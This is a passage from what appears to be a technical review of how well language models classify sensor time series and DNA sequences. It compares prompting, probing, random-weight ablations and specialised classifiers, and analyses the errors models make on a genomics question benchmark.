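| Whale call or noise | 4,000 × 1 | 2 | 4,501 | 0.190 | 0.672 | 0.597 | 0.778 |
| Type of lightning event | 319 × 1 | 7 | 73 | 0.036 | 0.223 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| Average | | | | 0.150 | 0.611 | 0.583 | 0.758 |

The other two models show a similar gap. Mistral scored 0.261 with a prompt and 0.649 with a probe, and Qwen scored 0.242 and 0.672.

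The prompted models often seem to have repeated one answer rather than guessed at random. On the whale recordings, Llama and Mistral both scored 0.190. Always giving the rarer class would score almost the same, while always giving the more common class would score 0.434. Schumacher and colleagues also sent identical prompts twenty times and counted an item as solved if any of the twenty answers was right. This raised the share of solved items only from 29.1% to 34.0%, whereas twenty independent guesses among two to twelve options would nearly always include the right one. A sampling setting with little randomness would also produce repeats. Letting the models reason step by step didn't fix the problem. In a smaller test, Llama improved from 0.174 to 0.220, Mistral fell from 0.340 to 0.296, and Qwen didn't change.

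An answer that hardly depends on the input fits the authors' conclusion that prompting understates what the models represent.

### How much of the probe's score comes from pretraining?

That conclusion holds only if the vectors contain something the model learned in pretraining, which the results for random weights make doubtful. Llama's probe beat Llama's prompt by 0.461. The copy of Llama with random weights beat the same prompt by 0.433, so about 94% of the gap appears without pretraining.

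The remaining 0.028 is the average gain from pretraining across six datasets. Pretraining helped on five of them, by 0.04 to 0.13, and hurt by 0.21 on the lightning data, which has only 70 training and 73 test recordings. Without the lightning data, the average gain is 0.075.

Separating the two kinds of input is more informative:

| Input to the probe | Random Llama | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
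| Digits | 0.572 | 0.547 | 0.579 | 0.633 |
| Plot | 0.172 | 0.678 | 0.596 | 0.621 |
| Digits and plot | 0.583 | 0.597 | 0.631 | 0.672 |

(Some printed averages for Llama and Mistral differ slightly from the mean of their six dataset scores, which explains the two figures for Llama with both inputs. On digits, the recomputed means are 0.563 for Llama and 0.568 for Mistral, both just below the random network.)

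On digits, pretraining adds nothing measurable to Llama. On the body-sensor activities, the largest test set, the random Llama scored 0.366 and the pretrained one 0.313. Qwen beat the random Llama, but it is a different and larger network, and there is no random Qwen to compare it with. Two text-only models also add little evidence that pretraining helps. Gemma's probe averaged 0.596, and the probe on GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 0.466, well below the random Llama.

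Schumacher and colleagues point to the much larger gap on plots, 0.506. But on all six datasets, the random network's score on plots equals, to three decimals, the score for always naming the most common class, so the probe evidently got nothing from the untrained vision component. The gap therefore mostly shows that a network needs a trained vision component to read a chart. A fairer estimate compares Llama's best result, 0.678, with the random network's best, 0.583. By that measure, pretraining adds about 0.1, and Llama is still 0.08 short of Moment.

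The paper anticipates some of these objections. It uses linear probes, chooses the regularisation by cross-validation and checks that the results are consistent across layers. All three pretrained models beat the random network when given both inputs, and the paper concludes that supervised training of the probe can't be the whole explanation. It also argues that the difference between probing and prompting is too large and too consistent to depend on having tried only one random network. This addresses the worry about luck, but not the stronger objection that a random network produces nearly the same difference, so the size of the difference is weak evidence of what the model learned. The paper also replies that many benchmarks require exactly the simple cues on which the probes may rely. That is a good reason to use a probe as a classifier, but a weaker reason to credit the language model,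 because a few lines of code can compute the same cues.

Schumacher and colleagues also trained a probe at every layer. Class information appeared early, by layer 1 or 2 in Qwen and around layer 5 in Llama with both inputs. Mistral needed about 12 layers for digits and 20 for plots. The researchers take this as a sign that the early layers work as a general-purpose encoder of sequences. But the random network reached its usual level at layer 1, so information can be readable early without any learning. The curves for the trained and the random Llama overlap throughout with digits alone, but with digits and plot the trained model does better from about layer 5 onward.

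### Do stronger models still score near chance?

Outside researchers can test closed models only by prompting them, and in 2025 the results were much like those for open models. *SensorLM* (2025), a paper about a model built for wearable sensors, used Gemini 2.0 as a baseline for recognising 20 activities. Gemini's class-balanced accuracy was 7%, compared with 5% for guessing and 31% for the specialised model. On the easier task of telling cardio from strength training, Gemini scored 50%, the same as chance.

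*TSAQA* (2026), a larger comparison, turns several kinds of time-series analysis into questions, including classification with descriptive labels such as "Cabernet Sauvignon" or "Shiraz".

| Model, without examples | Classification | Describing a series |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.4% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 78.5% |
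| Qwen3-8B (open, 8 billion parameters) | 50.5% | 66.9% |

Both columns show multiple-choice accuracy. GPT-4.1 is much better than the small Qwen model at describing a series, but no better at naming its class. It can evidently read the numbers, and probably doesn't know how each class looks in this particular dataset. A person wouldn't know this either, and could describe a curve measured from a glass of wine perfectly without knowing which grape it came from.

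Closed models can read signals fairly well in tests of description and reasoning. In *TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 75.7% of questions about trends, cycles and similar properties from numbers alone. Its best overall score was 55.6%, over 15 kinds of task that include forecasting and decision-making. These are not classification datasets, so the results don't overturn the near-chance finding.

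Giving a model a time series as both numbers and a plot helps in some tests and hurts in others. Yu and colleagues found that models often solved different questions with numbers than with plots, but made poor use of having both. In one part of *MMTS-BENCH* (2026), another set of questions about time series, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.68 with numbers, 0.72 with plots and 0.76 with both. Among the open models that Schumacher and colleagues prompted, adding the numbers to the plot lowered Mistral's average from 0.354 to 0.254 and Qwen's from 0.326 to 0.255, but raised Llama's from 0.132 to 0.160.

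There is little evidence from late 2026. *Zero-Shot Time-Series Question Answering via Decoupled Perception and Reasoning* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.8% on a sample of 412 questions from *TSAQA*. On the full benchmark, GPT-4.1 had scored 62.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.1%. The sampling error is about 5 points either way and the mix of questions may differ, so the lower score doesn't prove a decline, but it shows no large improvement either. The 57.8% covers all question types, and the paper gives no separate score for classification.

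Newer open models still classify time series poorly from a prompt. *TimesJev* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B classified human activities with 22.8% accuracy, close to chance, even though it wrote about 1,500 tokens per question on average across the benchmark. Its predecessor, Qwen3-8B, labelled a large share of all moving activities as climbing stairs. Decider-4B, a smaller model that chooses directly among the options without writing any reasoning, reached 40.0%, so the way a model gives its answer may account for part of the failure. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on labelled examples made a much larger difference, raising its accuracy to 76.8%.

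The same study shows that the missing knowledge can be simple. Its trained classifier recognised sitting mainly from the median acceleration along one axis, and shuffling that value between recordings cut accuracy on sitting from 93.1% to 24.1%. General knowledge about sitting isn't enough to predict the value, because the value depends on how the person wore the sensor.

On dataset labels, closed models up to about GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also score near chance, with exceptions such as the whale calls. Whether the strongest models of late 2026 do too is an open question. Better chart reading would help with classes that have a textbook shape, but much less with labels that depend on the sensor or the people in the study.

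### Labelled examples in the prompt

Labelled examples mostly don't help when time series are written as digits, though they should if a model mainly lacks knowledge of what the classes look like. Two examples per class failed to help the open models in Schumacher and colleagues' test, and Liu and colleagues found that examples written as digits often lowered accuracy. One cause is length. A whale recording takes 60,000 tokens, so a 128,000-token prompt has room for the test recording and only one example, which leaves one of the task's two classes without an example.

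Plots leave room for more. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o between one and six plotted examples per class:

| Task | Guessing | Digits, with examples | Plot, no examples | Plot, with examples | Best of eight trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale call or noise | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 91.0% | 82.1% |
| Type of lightning event | 14.3% | 35.7% | 24.9% | 64.3% | 61.9% |
| Heart rhythm | 25.0% | 31.3% | 26.3% | 43.8% | 26.4% |
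| Muscle disease | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Desktop or laptop | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.7% | 63.6% | 67.2% |
| Activities, smartphone | 16.7% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 89.9% |

Plotted examples raised accuracy on all six tasks, and on four of them GPT-4o beat every trained model. I trust the first result more than the second. The researchers ran the language model on only a subset of each test set, and the scores suggest that some subsets were tiny. The 91.7% on muscle disease looks like 11 correct out of 12, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to nearly 100%. The trained models were also weak. On heart rhythm they scored between 22% and 26%, where guessing would score 25%, so they had learned almost nothing. On muscle disease, Moment made no errors in Schumacher and colleagues' test.

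Other evidence suggests that examples in the prompt help when the model can use them. *Wi-Chat* (2025) describes a system that recognises human activities from disturbances in a Wi-Fi signal. GPT-4o's accuracy on this task was 62% without examples and 77% with four.

The choice of examples may matter as much as their number. Sui, Xu and Hu (2025), in *Training-Free Time Series Classification via In-Context Reasoning with LLM Agents*, selected examples separately for each test recording. Their program ranks the channels by how well each separates the classes in the training set, and keeps the best. For each of these channels, it finds the labelled recordings closest to the new one by dynamic time warping. A language model compares the new recording with these neighbours and returns a label and a confidence, and a weighted vote across channels decides the final label. The method trains no model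 but uses the whole labelled training set.

Averaged over nine datasets, DeepSeek R1 scored 32.5% when prompted directly and 46.6% inside this system. Qwen3 reached 47.3%. On three of the datasets, Sui and colleagues removed one component at a time. The full system scored 41.2%. Replacing the retrieved examples with ones drawn at random from each class gave 33.6%, and copying the nearest neighbour's label without using the language model gave 31.5%. Both the retrieval and the model's comparison therefore seem to contribute. But two of these three datasets appear to have only 15 test recordings each, so a single recording changes the score on either one by 6.7 points.

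The paper also reports that the system beats a range of trained classifiers, which is hard to accept. On ERing, a dataset of hand gestures, all ten comparison methods scored exactly 13.3%, which suggests a fault in the set-up, and the best version of the system scored 24.4%. *RocketPFN* (2026), which presents a specialised time-series classifier, reports 97.4% on the same dataset, though averaged over 30 random splits instead of the official one. On EigenWorms, which records the movements of worms, the specialised classifier scored 91.9% and the system with Qwen3 scored 61.1%.

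## Does a pretrained language model improve a trained time-series classifier?

A language model that does poorly from a prompt may still be useful as part of a trained classifier. Trained layers can turn the numbers into vectors and learn from labelled recordings which output belongs to which class, tasks that prompting leaves to the model. Several research groups have built such systems. When other groups removed the language model to test its contribution, classification accuracy mostly stayed the same.

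### The patch pipeline

The common design goes back to One-Fits-All, a 2023 system that some papers call GPT4TS. It places GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, between two small trained layers. Liu, Heshmati and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM4TS*, describe the steps for a system of their own. Suppose the task is to recognise eight arm gestures from recordings with 315 time steps and three acceleration channels:

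1. The program normalises each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. It cuts the recording into patches. Patches of 15 steps give 21 patches, each with 15 × 3 = 45 numbers.
3. A trained matrix turns each patch into a vector of the size that GPT-2 uses for a token, 768 numbers. The matrix has 45 × 768 = 34,560 weights.
4. The 21 vectors pass through GPT-2 in place of token vectors. GPT-2's attention and feedforward weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only its position vectors and its normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network.
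5. The program pools the 21 outputs into one vector, and a trained linear layer turns that vector into eight class scores.

In symbols, with $x_p$ for patch $p$ and LM for the language model:

$$z_p = W x_p + b, \qquad \hat{y} = \text{softmax}\big(U \cdot \text{pool}(\text{LM}(z_1, \dots, z_N))\big)$$

Training determines the values of $W$, $b$ and $U$. Without the language model, little more than a linear classifier remains. A researcher can therefore replace the language model with something that needs less compute, retrain the rest on the same labels and compare the scores.

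Other systems do more to make the patches resemble language. Time-LLM matches each patch to word vectors through an attention layer, adds a text description of the data, and feeds both to a frozen 32-layer Llama. S2IP splits a series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder, and puts the most similar text vectors in front of them. CALF runs one language model on text-derived features and another, tuned with LoRA, on the series, and trains their predictions to agree.

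### Taking the language model out

Doubts about these systems began with forecasting. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three popular forecasting systems or replaced it with a basic attention layer. Forecasts got no worse, and in most cases they improved. Pretraining gave no advantage over training from scratch, even when data were scarce. These results don't establish whether language models help with classification, because a forecaster extends recent values, which a linear rule often does well, whereas a classifier has to find whatever separates the classes.

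Zheng, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis*, extended the test to classification, anomaly detection and imputation (filling in missing readings). They replaced the language model in the four systems above with five alternatives. One alternative was the same network with random weights, in which they trained only the normalisation layers. The table shows average accuracy on ten datasets from the UEA archive, a public collection of mostly multichannel recordings.

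| System | Pretrained language model | Random weights | Linear layer | Attention layer | Small transformer | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Fits-All | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| Time-LLM | 37.7% | 37.4% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 36.6% | 40.8% |
| CALF | 69.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 69.2% |
| S2IP | 69.0% | 68.7% | 67.7% | 69.0% | 67.7% | 69.2% |

In all four systems, the pretrained and randomly initialised versions differed by less than half a point, so pretraining on text had no visible effect. Deleting the network raised Time-LLM's score by 3.2 points, lowered CALF's by 0.6 and hardly changed the other two. One-Fits-All has 82 million parameters with GPT-2 and 1.1 million without it.

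One-Fits-All is also the fairest test, because it is the only one of the four that came with a classification version. Zheng and colleagues had to adapt the other three, which were built for forecasting, by changing the output layer and searching for a new learning rate. They attribute Time-LLM's low scores to its use of a separate prompt for each channel, which often causes it to miss relations between channels.

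The same method can detect a contribution where there is one. When One-Fits-All filled in missing readings from an electricity transformer, the mean squared error was 0.027 with the pretrained GPT-2, 0.042 with random weights and 0.083 with GPT-2 removed, so both the architecture and the pretraining helped. But across all six imputation datasets, the pretrained and random versions each had the lowest error on three. The pretrained version had the lowest squared error in only 4 of 32 forecasting comparisons and came first in 3 of 20 for anomaly detection.

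Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation they call pseudo-alignment. A language model can apply what it learned from text only if the patch vectors are distributed roughly like the token vectors it saw in training. They plotted both sets in two dimensions and found that tuning the normalisation layers moved the centre of the patch vectors towards the tokens but did not change how the patch vectors were arranged around that centre. The plots come from forecasting data, and two-dimensional plots of vectors with hundreds of entries can mislead, but the explanation fits the near-identical scores of pretrained and random networks.

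### A reply that adds a picture

Liu, Heshmati and colleagues ran a similar ablation, and their results favoured the language model. Their system, MLLM4TS, also draws the recording as a set of coloured line plots. CLIP, a frozen image encoder pretrained on captioned pictures, turns the plots into vectors, and the system adds each vector to the patch that covers the same stretch of time. They compared GPT-2 with a single attention layer on ten UEA datasets, averaging over five runs for their own system. One dataset, of spoken Arabic digits, strongly affects the result, so the table also gives the averages without it.

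| Input | Datasets | GPT-2 | One attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | All ten | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Numbers | Without spoken digits | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| Numbers and plots | All ten | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| Numbers and plots | Without spoken digits | 74.2% | 69.6% |

With numbers alone, GPT-2's lead over a single attention layer comes entirely from the spoken digits dataset, where GPT-2 scored 99.3% and the attention layer 73.8%. Small transformers trained from scratch score 97% or more on that dataset in the same paper, so the attention layer is a weak baseline there.

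The result with plots is much stronger, because GPT-2 was ahead on all ten datasets, and it is the best evidence in this group of studies that the language model contributes something. But the ablation replaces a deep pretrained network with one layer, so the gain could come from depth, from pretraining on text or from both. It doesn't include a GPT-2 with random weights, which would separate the two. Replacing GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with a Qwen3 model (1.7 billion) brought no further gain. If the gain came from knowledge of language, one might expect the larger model to help, although Liu, Heshmati and colleagues suggest that it may overfit.

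### Which encoder to put in front

The pipelines above use a single matrix to turn patches into vectors. In *An Exploratory Study to Repurpose LLMs to a Unified Architecture*, He and Li (2026) asked whether a better encoder would let the language model contribute more. They trained five kinds of encoder, each with and without a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama after it, on the 2015 edition of the UCR archive. UCR is the single-channel counterpart of UEA and the standard test in this field.

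| Encoder | Alone | With Llama | Alone, at lowest loss | With Llama, at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (parallel filters of several lengths) | 71.2% | 74.2% | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| ResNet (deep convolutional network) | 70.7% | 69.6% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Plain convolutional network | 68.6% | 62.3% | 57.5% | 47.3% |
| Fully connected network | 62.4% | 56.8% | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| Transformer | 42.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 34.9% |

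The first two columns give the maximum test accuracy, which appears to be the best score that a model reached at any point in training. Picking that point requires the test labels, so the last two columns are more reliable. In both pairs of columns, the language model improved only the Inception encoder's results, by 2 to 3 points.

Without Llama, the three convolutional encoders had the highest maximum accuracy. The transformer, which lacks their priors and often had only a small training set, came last by a wide margin. He and Li suspect that Inception gains from Llama because its filters cover several time scales while the network stays small enough to train on little data. That is plausible, and a small search over ten datasets gave slightly better results with more and longer filters. But it doesn't explain why adding a language model would help, and without a comparison to a randomly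 initialised Llama, we can't tell whether the text pretraining matters.

The baselines are also low. InceptionTime, a well-tuned classifier built from the same kind of layer, averages 88.2% on 90 UCR datasets in the results that *RocketPFN* compiles. The two selections of datasets differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. Llama's 3-point gain may come from compensating for a poorly trained encoder, which better training would have improved more.

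### Fine-tuning on time-series questions

Some researchers skip the separate encoder and fine-tune the language model on recordings written out in the prompt. In *TimesJev* (October 2026), which supplied the earlier result on human activities, doing this with LoRA on a set of time-series questions raised Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy from 54.3% to 86.9%. The model also stopped writing long chains of reasoning, and its average response time fell from 12.5 seconds to 0.1 seconds.

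Seven fine-tuned models scored between 70.8% and 79.0% on activity recognition, the only classification task in the set. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, scored highest, which suggests that the labelled recordings matter far more than model size. But fine-tuning isn't reliable by itself. Three models that another group had fine-tuned on the same questions scored only 9.4%, 38.2% and 45.0%.

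The paper's own system leaves the language model frozen. It computes a library of statistics from each recording, such as the median acceleration along an axis, learns which few to keep, and trains a small encoder to turn them into vectors the model can take as input. On activities, it reached 80.0% with the 2-billion-parameter model, one point more than LoRA fine-tuning of the same model. Overall, it scored 87.0% against 85.8% for LoRA. When the researchers shuffled the statistics between recordings, accuracy on activities and anomalies fell to about chance, so the system relies on the signal. Accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, so many of them can be answered from the wording alone, and the overall averages overstate what the models learned about signals.

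The main comparison includes no conventional classifier trained on the same recordings. A conventional classifier might also reach 80% using a small set of statistics, in which case the language model would add little beyond the ability to take the question in words.

### Specialised methods on the same archives

Researchers have tested several families of specialised methods on UCR, so it allows a broader comparison. Time-series foundation models are networks pretrained on large collections of signals. Two common ones are MOMENT, which learned to reconstruct hidden parts of 13 million series, and the much smaller Mantis, which learned to give similar vectors to two distorted versions of the same series. Researchers usually freeze such a model and, as in probing, train only a classifier on top.

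A frozen vision model can do the same job. TiViT (Roschmann, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025, *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification*) turns each series into a grey image. It splits a series of 400 steps into 191 overlapping segments of 20 steps, stacks them as rows with brightness showing the value, and resizes the result to a square. A transformer pretrained on captioned photographs processes the image, and a logistic regression classifies the series from the average of the vectors in a middle layer. Layers between 40% and 70% of the way through the network worked best. These grey images scored 81.6%, against 80.7% for line plots.

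In-context classifiers need no training for a new dataset. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (Fang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents TIC-FM, which reads the whole labelled training set together with the test series and predicts all the test labels in one pass. RocketPFN computes random-kernel features, as ROCKET does, and passes them to TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables to classify new rows from labelled ones.

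| Method | 128 UCR datasets, official splits (Roschmann and colleagues) | 128 UCR datasets, official splits (Fang and colleagues) | 92 UCR datasets, 30 splits each (*RocketPFN*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT | 79.0% | 78.0% | |
| Mantis | 80.1% | 79.1% | |
| TIC-FM | | 80.0% | |
| TiViT | 81.6% | | |
| TiViT and Mantis combined | 83.1% | | |
| ROCKET | | | 88.2% |
| HIVE-COTE 2 | | | 90.0% |
| RocketPFN | | | 90.0% |

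The last column can't be compared directly with the other two because it leaves out datasets with more than ten classes, which TabPFN doesn't support, and averages over 29 random splits as well as the official one. The first two columns use the same data but different classifiers on top of the frozen models, which probably explains why MOMENT and Mantis each score about a point higher in the first column. TiViT's lead over TIC-FM is therefore smaller than it looks.

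The choice of classifier can matter far more than that. Fang and colleagues tested five classifiers on MOMENT's frozen vectors, and accuracy ranged from 44.5% with a one-layer neural network to 78.0% with a support vector machine.

Two head-to-head tests get around the difference in datasets. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, ranked about twenty methods on each of the 128 UCR datasets and averaged the ranks, so that lower is better:

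| Method | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2 | Ensemble of four kinds of specialised classifier | 5.16 |
| MultiRocket-Hydra | Random kernels, with more statistics for each | 6.27 |
| ROCKET | Random kernels | 7.62 |
| Mantis | Time-series foundation model | 8.07 |
| InceptionTime | Convolutional network | 9.41 |
| GPT4TS | Pipeline with GPT-2 | 17.06 |
| MOMENT | Time-series foundation model | 17.58 |

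GPT4TS (also called One-Fits-All) finished near the bottom and was best on only 4 datasets, compared with 31 for HIVE-COTE 2. MOMENT, which was pretrained on time series, did no better, so that kind of pretraining doesn't guarantee a good classifier either. HIVE-COTE 2 performs better but takes hours to days to train on each dataset.

The RocketPFN paper compares random-kernel features with the output vectors of three pretrained models, MOMENT, Mantis and a newer version of Mantis, using TabPFN as the classifier on 103 UCR datasets. The random kernels did clearly better than each pretrained model, even with only 200 features, fewer than any of those models supplies. MOMENT and Mantis did worse even though they had seen the archive's training series, without labels, during pretraining.

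Without the kernels, TabPFN loses the benefit of the assumptions built into them. Given the raw readings as a plain row of numbers, it averaged 84.7% accuracy on 90 datasets, against 88.2% for ROCKET. In one artificial dataset, both classes are random noise, but one also contains a short triangular pulse at a random position. TabPFN scored about 50% (chance) on the raw readings and close to 100% on the kernel features. The 20 training series were far too few to show the pulse at every position.

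The multichannel results look better for language models, but they rest on fewer datasets. On the ten UEA datasets of Liu, Heshmati and colleagues, MLLM4TS averaged 76.7%, ahead of UniTS, a foundation model for time series, at 75.0%, One-Fits-All at 72.2% and MOMENT at 68.4%. ROCKET averaged 72.5%, but it scored only 71.2% on the spoken digits, where most of the neural networks in the table exceed 95%. That looks like a faulty baseline, and a score of 99% there would raise ROCKET's average to 75.3%. ROCKET also has a wide lead, 58.8% to 40.0%, on a handwriting dataset with 26 classes and only 150 training recordings.

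TiViT's claim to the best published results has a similar weakness, since Roschmann and colleagues compare it with neural networks and dynamic time warping but not with ROCKET or HIVE-COTE 2. *Big Models, Small Gains* (November 2026), which covers forecasting models used as classifiers, finds the same omission in earlier work and notes that specialised methods match or beat foundation models wherever the two have been compared. It also argues for random-weight controls, which, as far as its authors know, nobody had applied to forecasting models used as classifiers. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares seven pretrained models on the UEA archive with randomly initialised copies, and with ROCKET and two other specialised methods.

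## Can a language model classify raw DNA from a prompt?

In tests of language models from late 2025, what the models had learned about DNA helped when the input was itself a short, well-known signal, or when the overall mix of letters was enough to identify the class. They did little better than guessing when they had to find a signal inside a longer sequence. DNA should still suit a language model better than a sensor recording does, because it is already a string of letters and textbooks describe many of its signals in words. A model may therefore have read what a promoter looks like even if nobody trained it to find one.

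### The signals behind the labels

Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by attaching to DNA. Each binds best to a short pattern of letters, called its motif, but usually still binds if a few letters differ. Promoters and enhancers both contain many such binding sites. Human promoters also tend to be rich in G and C, so a classifier that only counted letters could tell many promoters from enhancers.

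Splice sites are harder to spot. After copying a gene, the cell cuts out stretches called introns and joins the rest. Nearly every intron begins with GT (the donor site) and ends with AG (the acceptor site), but a random 600-letter fragment contains about 37 of each pair. A classifier therefore has to use the surrounding letters too. A typical donor site continues as GTAAGT or GTGAGT, but even those strings appear in roughly one random fragment in four.

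Some histone marks are associated with open chromatin, where the cell's machinery can reach the DNA, and others with tightly packed, silent DNA. The marks differ between cell types even though the DNA is nearly identical, so a classifier must capture how a particular cell type treats a sequence.

### Results by task

*GenomeQA*, which Long and colleagues published in April 2026, has 5,200 questions about sequences of 6 to 1,000 letters. Half are yes-or-no questions and half have four options. In a typical four-option question, the model has to pick which of four DNA sequences contains a feature such as a promoter. The researchers tested six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Max, with the same instructions and no solved examples.

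| Task | Letters | Yes or no: Gemini 3 Pro | Yes or no: other five | Four-way: Gemini 3 Pro | Four-way: other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which transcription factor a motif belongs to | 6–20 | 84.0% | 63–73% | 92.0% | 65–81% |
| Animal, bacterium or virus | 1,000 | 78.8% | 57–65% | 77.0% | 53–65% |
| Enhancer or promoter | 400 | 67.8% | 55–71% | 66.0% | 36–63% |
| Binding site of a transcription factor | 100 | 59.8% | 52–57% | 59.0% | 34–50% |
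| Histone mark or open chromatin | 1,000 | 57.2% | 51–54% | 37.8% | 32–36% |
| Splice site | 600 | 50.0% | 48–54% | 33.4% | 26–28% |
| Average | | 66.3% | 57–61% | 60.9% | 42–53% |

The averages flatter the models a little. They count all six tasks equally, but the motif task, the easiest for Gemini, has only 100 questions in each format, against 500 for the others. If every question counts equally, Gemini's averages fall to 63.5% and 56.1%. (For Qwen3-Max, the paper's text and table give different averages. The table's figure of 45.3% on four-way questions is the one that matches the six task scores.)

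The models beat random guessing on average but not on every task, although Long and colleagues write that they did so consistently. On yes-or-no questions about splice sites, four of the six models scored 50% or less. On the four-way version, guessing would usually score between about 21% and 29%, and only Gemini scored higher.

All six models gained more over chance on four-way questions than on yes-or-no questions. Long and colleagues suggest that the options give a model something to compare, which seems right. A model choosing among four sequences only has to rank them, but to answer yes or no it needs a threshold for how promoter-like a sequence must be, which the prompt doesn't give.

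The score for telling animals, bacteria and viruses apart may partly reflect recall of training data. The fragments come from 16 species, including humans, *E. coli* and other well-studied organisms, and their genomes have been public for years.

### Naming a motif and finding one

The motif and binding-site tasks cover the same 20 transcription factors, so comparing them gives some idea of how much accuracy drops when a model has to search for the motif. Gemini chose correctly among four options 92% of the time when given the motif alone, and 59% of the time when the motif lay somewhere in a 100-letter window. Part of that drop comes from binding-site questions that don't name the protein, but a drop is consistent with the rest of the table. Databases and papers print motifs as short strings, so a model can match one to text it saw in training. To find an inexact copy in a longer sequence,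 it has to compare the pattern with every position, which a convolution does by design.

The instructions may have made the search harder by telling the models to assume that each sequence ran in its functional direction and not to check the reverse complement unless asked. A transcription factor can bind a motif on either strand, so the prompt discouraged the models from using the strand symmetry that is built into Caduceus. Long and colleagues compared these instructions with a simpler prompt that lacked this rule, but they used only 90 questions and changed much else at the same time.

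### When the question only implies the target

Long and colleagues tested whether a model can work out which DNA pattern to look for. They used CTCF, a transcription factor that holds loops of DNA in place, and wrote two versions of each question about the same sequences. One named CTCF and asked about its binding site. The other asked which sequence is associated with the formation of DNA loops, so the model had to infer that the question was about CTCF and then look for its motif, which resembles CCACCAGGGGGCGC.

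| Model | Yes or no, named | Yes or no, implied | Four-way, named | Four-way, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.1% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.1% | 52.4% | 63.9% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7% | 60.2% | 67.5% | 44.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 61.4% | 54.8% | 58.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.5% | 45.8% | 67.5% | 24.1% |
| Llama 4 | 58.4% | 50.0% | 38.0% | 24.1% |

The percentages correspond to 166 questions in each format. With 166 four-choice questions, a score of 27.1% is indistinguishable from guessing, so every model except Gemini fell to chance on the implied version. Five of the six models ran with reasoning mode on.

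The role of CTCF is textbook knowledge, and the scores in the named version show that most of the models could detect its motif to some degree. Long and colleagues conclude that having to infer the target causes much of the difficulty. The results are consistent with that, but they don't show which step failed. A model may not have identified CTCF as the target, or it may have done so and then given more weight to other cues. The implied question is also less specific. Loops bring enhancers into contact with promoters, so a model could reasonably prefer a sequence that looks like a busy promoter, and several of the other transcription factors in the test bind mostly in promoters. Checking how often the models' written analyses mention CTCF would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports only accuracy.

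Users would do better to name the pattern they are looking for. To find out whether a sequence might anchor a loop, for example, they could ask directly about CTCF.

### Four kinds of error

Long and colleagues also read 200 of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers, with the short analysis the model wrote for each, and sorted the errors into four types.

The largest group of errors, 47%, came from relying too heavily on a familiar element. In one question, Gemini had to classify whether a sequence from K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells, lay in open chromatin. It identified an Alu element, a repeat that occurs more than a million times in the human genome. Cells usually silence these repeats, so Gemini classified the sequence as closed. This copy was open, and Long and colleagues say the model overlooked its high GC content, which pointed to open chromatin. A specialised model learns from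 thousands of labelled examples how much weight to give an Alu element in K562 cells when other features suggest open chromatin. On this explanation, the errors would reflect a gap in training data more than in architecture. This is an inference, because nobody gave Gemini such examples to see if the errors went away.

In 32% of the errors, the model relied on base composition. It estimated one fragment's GC content at over 70%, took this as characteristic of a group of soil bacteria and answered "prokaryote", but the fragment came from a virus. The reasoning was sensible given what occurs in nature, but the test contains only three bacteria, none with a GC content much above 50%, and its only species whose genome averages close to 70% is a herpesvirus. A classifier trained on these labels would have learned that quickly. This type of error is harder to attribute to a missing architectural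 prior, since models built for DNA also use composition. For instance, composition accounted for most of Evo 2's apparent strand symmetry.

In 13% of the cases, the model cited evidence that was not in the sequence. In one case, it classified an enhancer as a promoter on the basis of the strings GGGCGG and CCGCCC, which are the same binding site read from either strand. Neither string occurs in the fragment. These errors are the ones most plausibly linked to a missing prior. A convolution over single letters gives its top score for GGGCGG only if those six letters are present, whereas a chatbot reads DNA in chunks produced by a tokeniser designed for ordinary text. By Long and colleagues' count, a question with a 1,000-letter sequence takes about 400 tokens, or roughly two and a half letters per token, so a motif may be split differently each time it appears. But language models also make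 copying errors in other kinds of long input, and Long and colleagues didn't rerun the questions with the letters spaced apart, so tokenisation is a possible but unproven cause.

The remaining 8% were analyses of scrambled sequences, which serve as negative examples in some splice-site questions. Each has exactly as many GTs and AGs as the real sequence it came from. Gemini reported a strong donor motif in one of them and argued that such a well-preserved motif must be real. It had no good estimate of how often a motif like that arises by chance. A model pretrained on genomes learns something about these background rates by predicting DNA letters. Gemini may lack that knowledge, though again no experiment has tested this.

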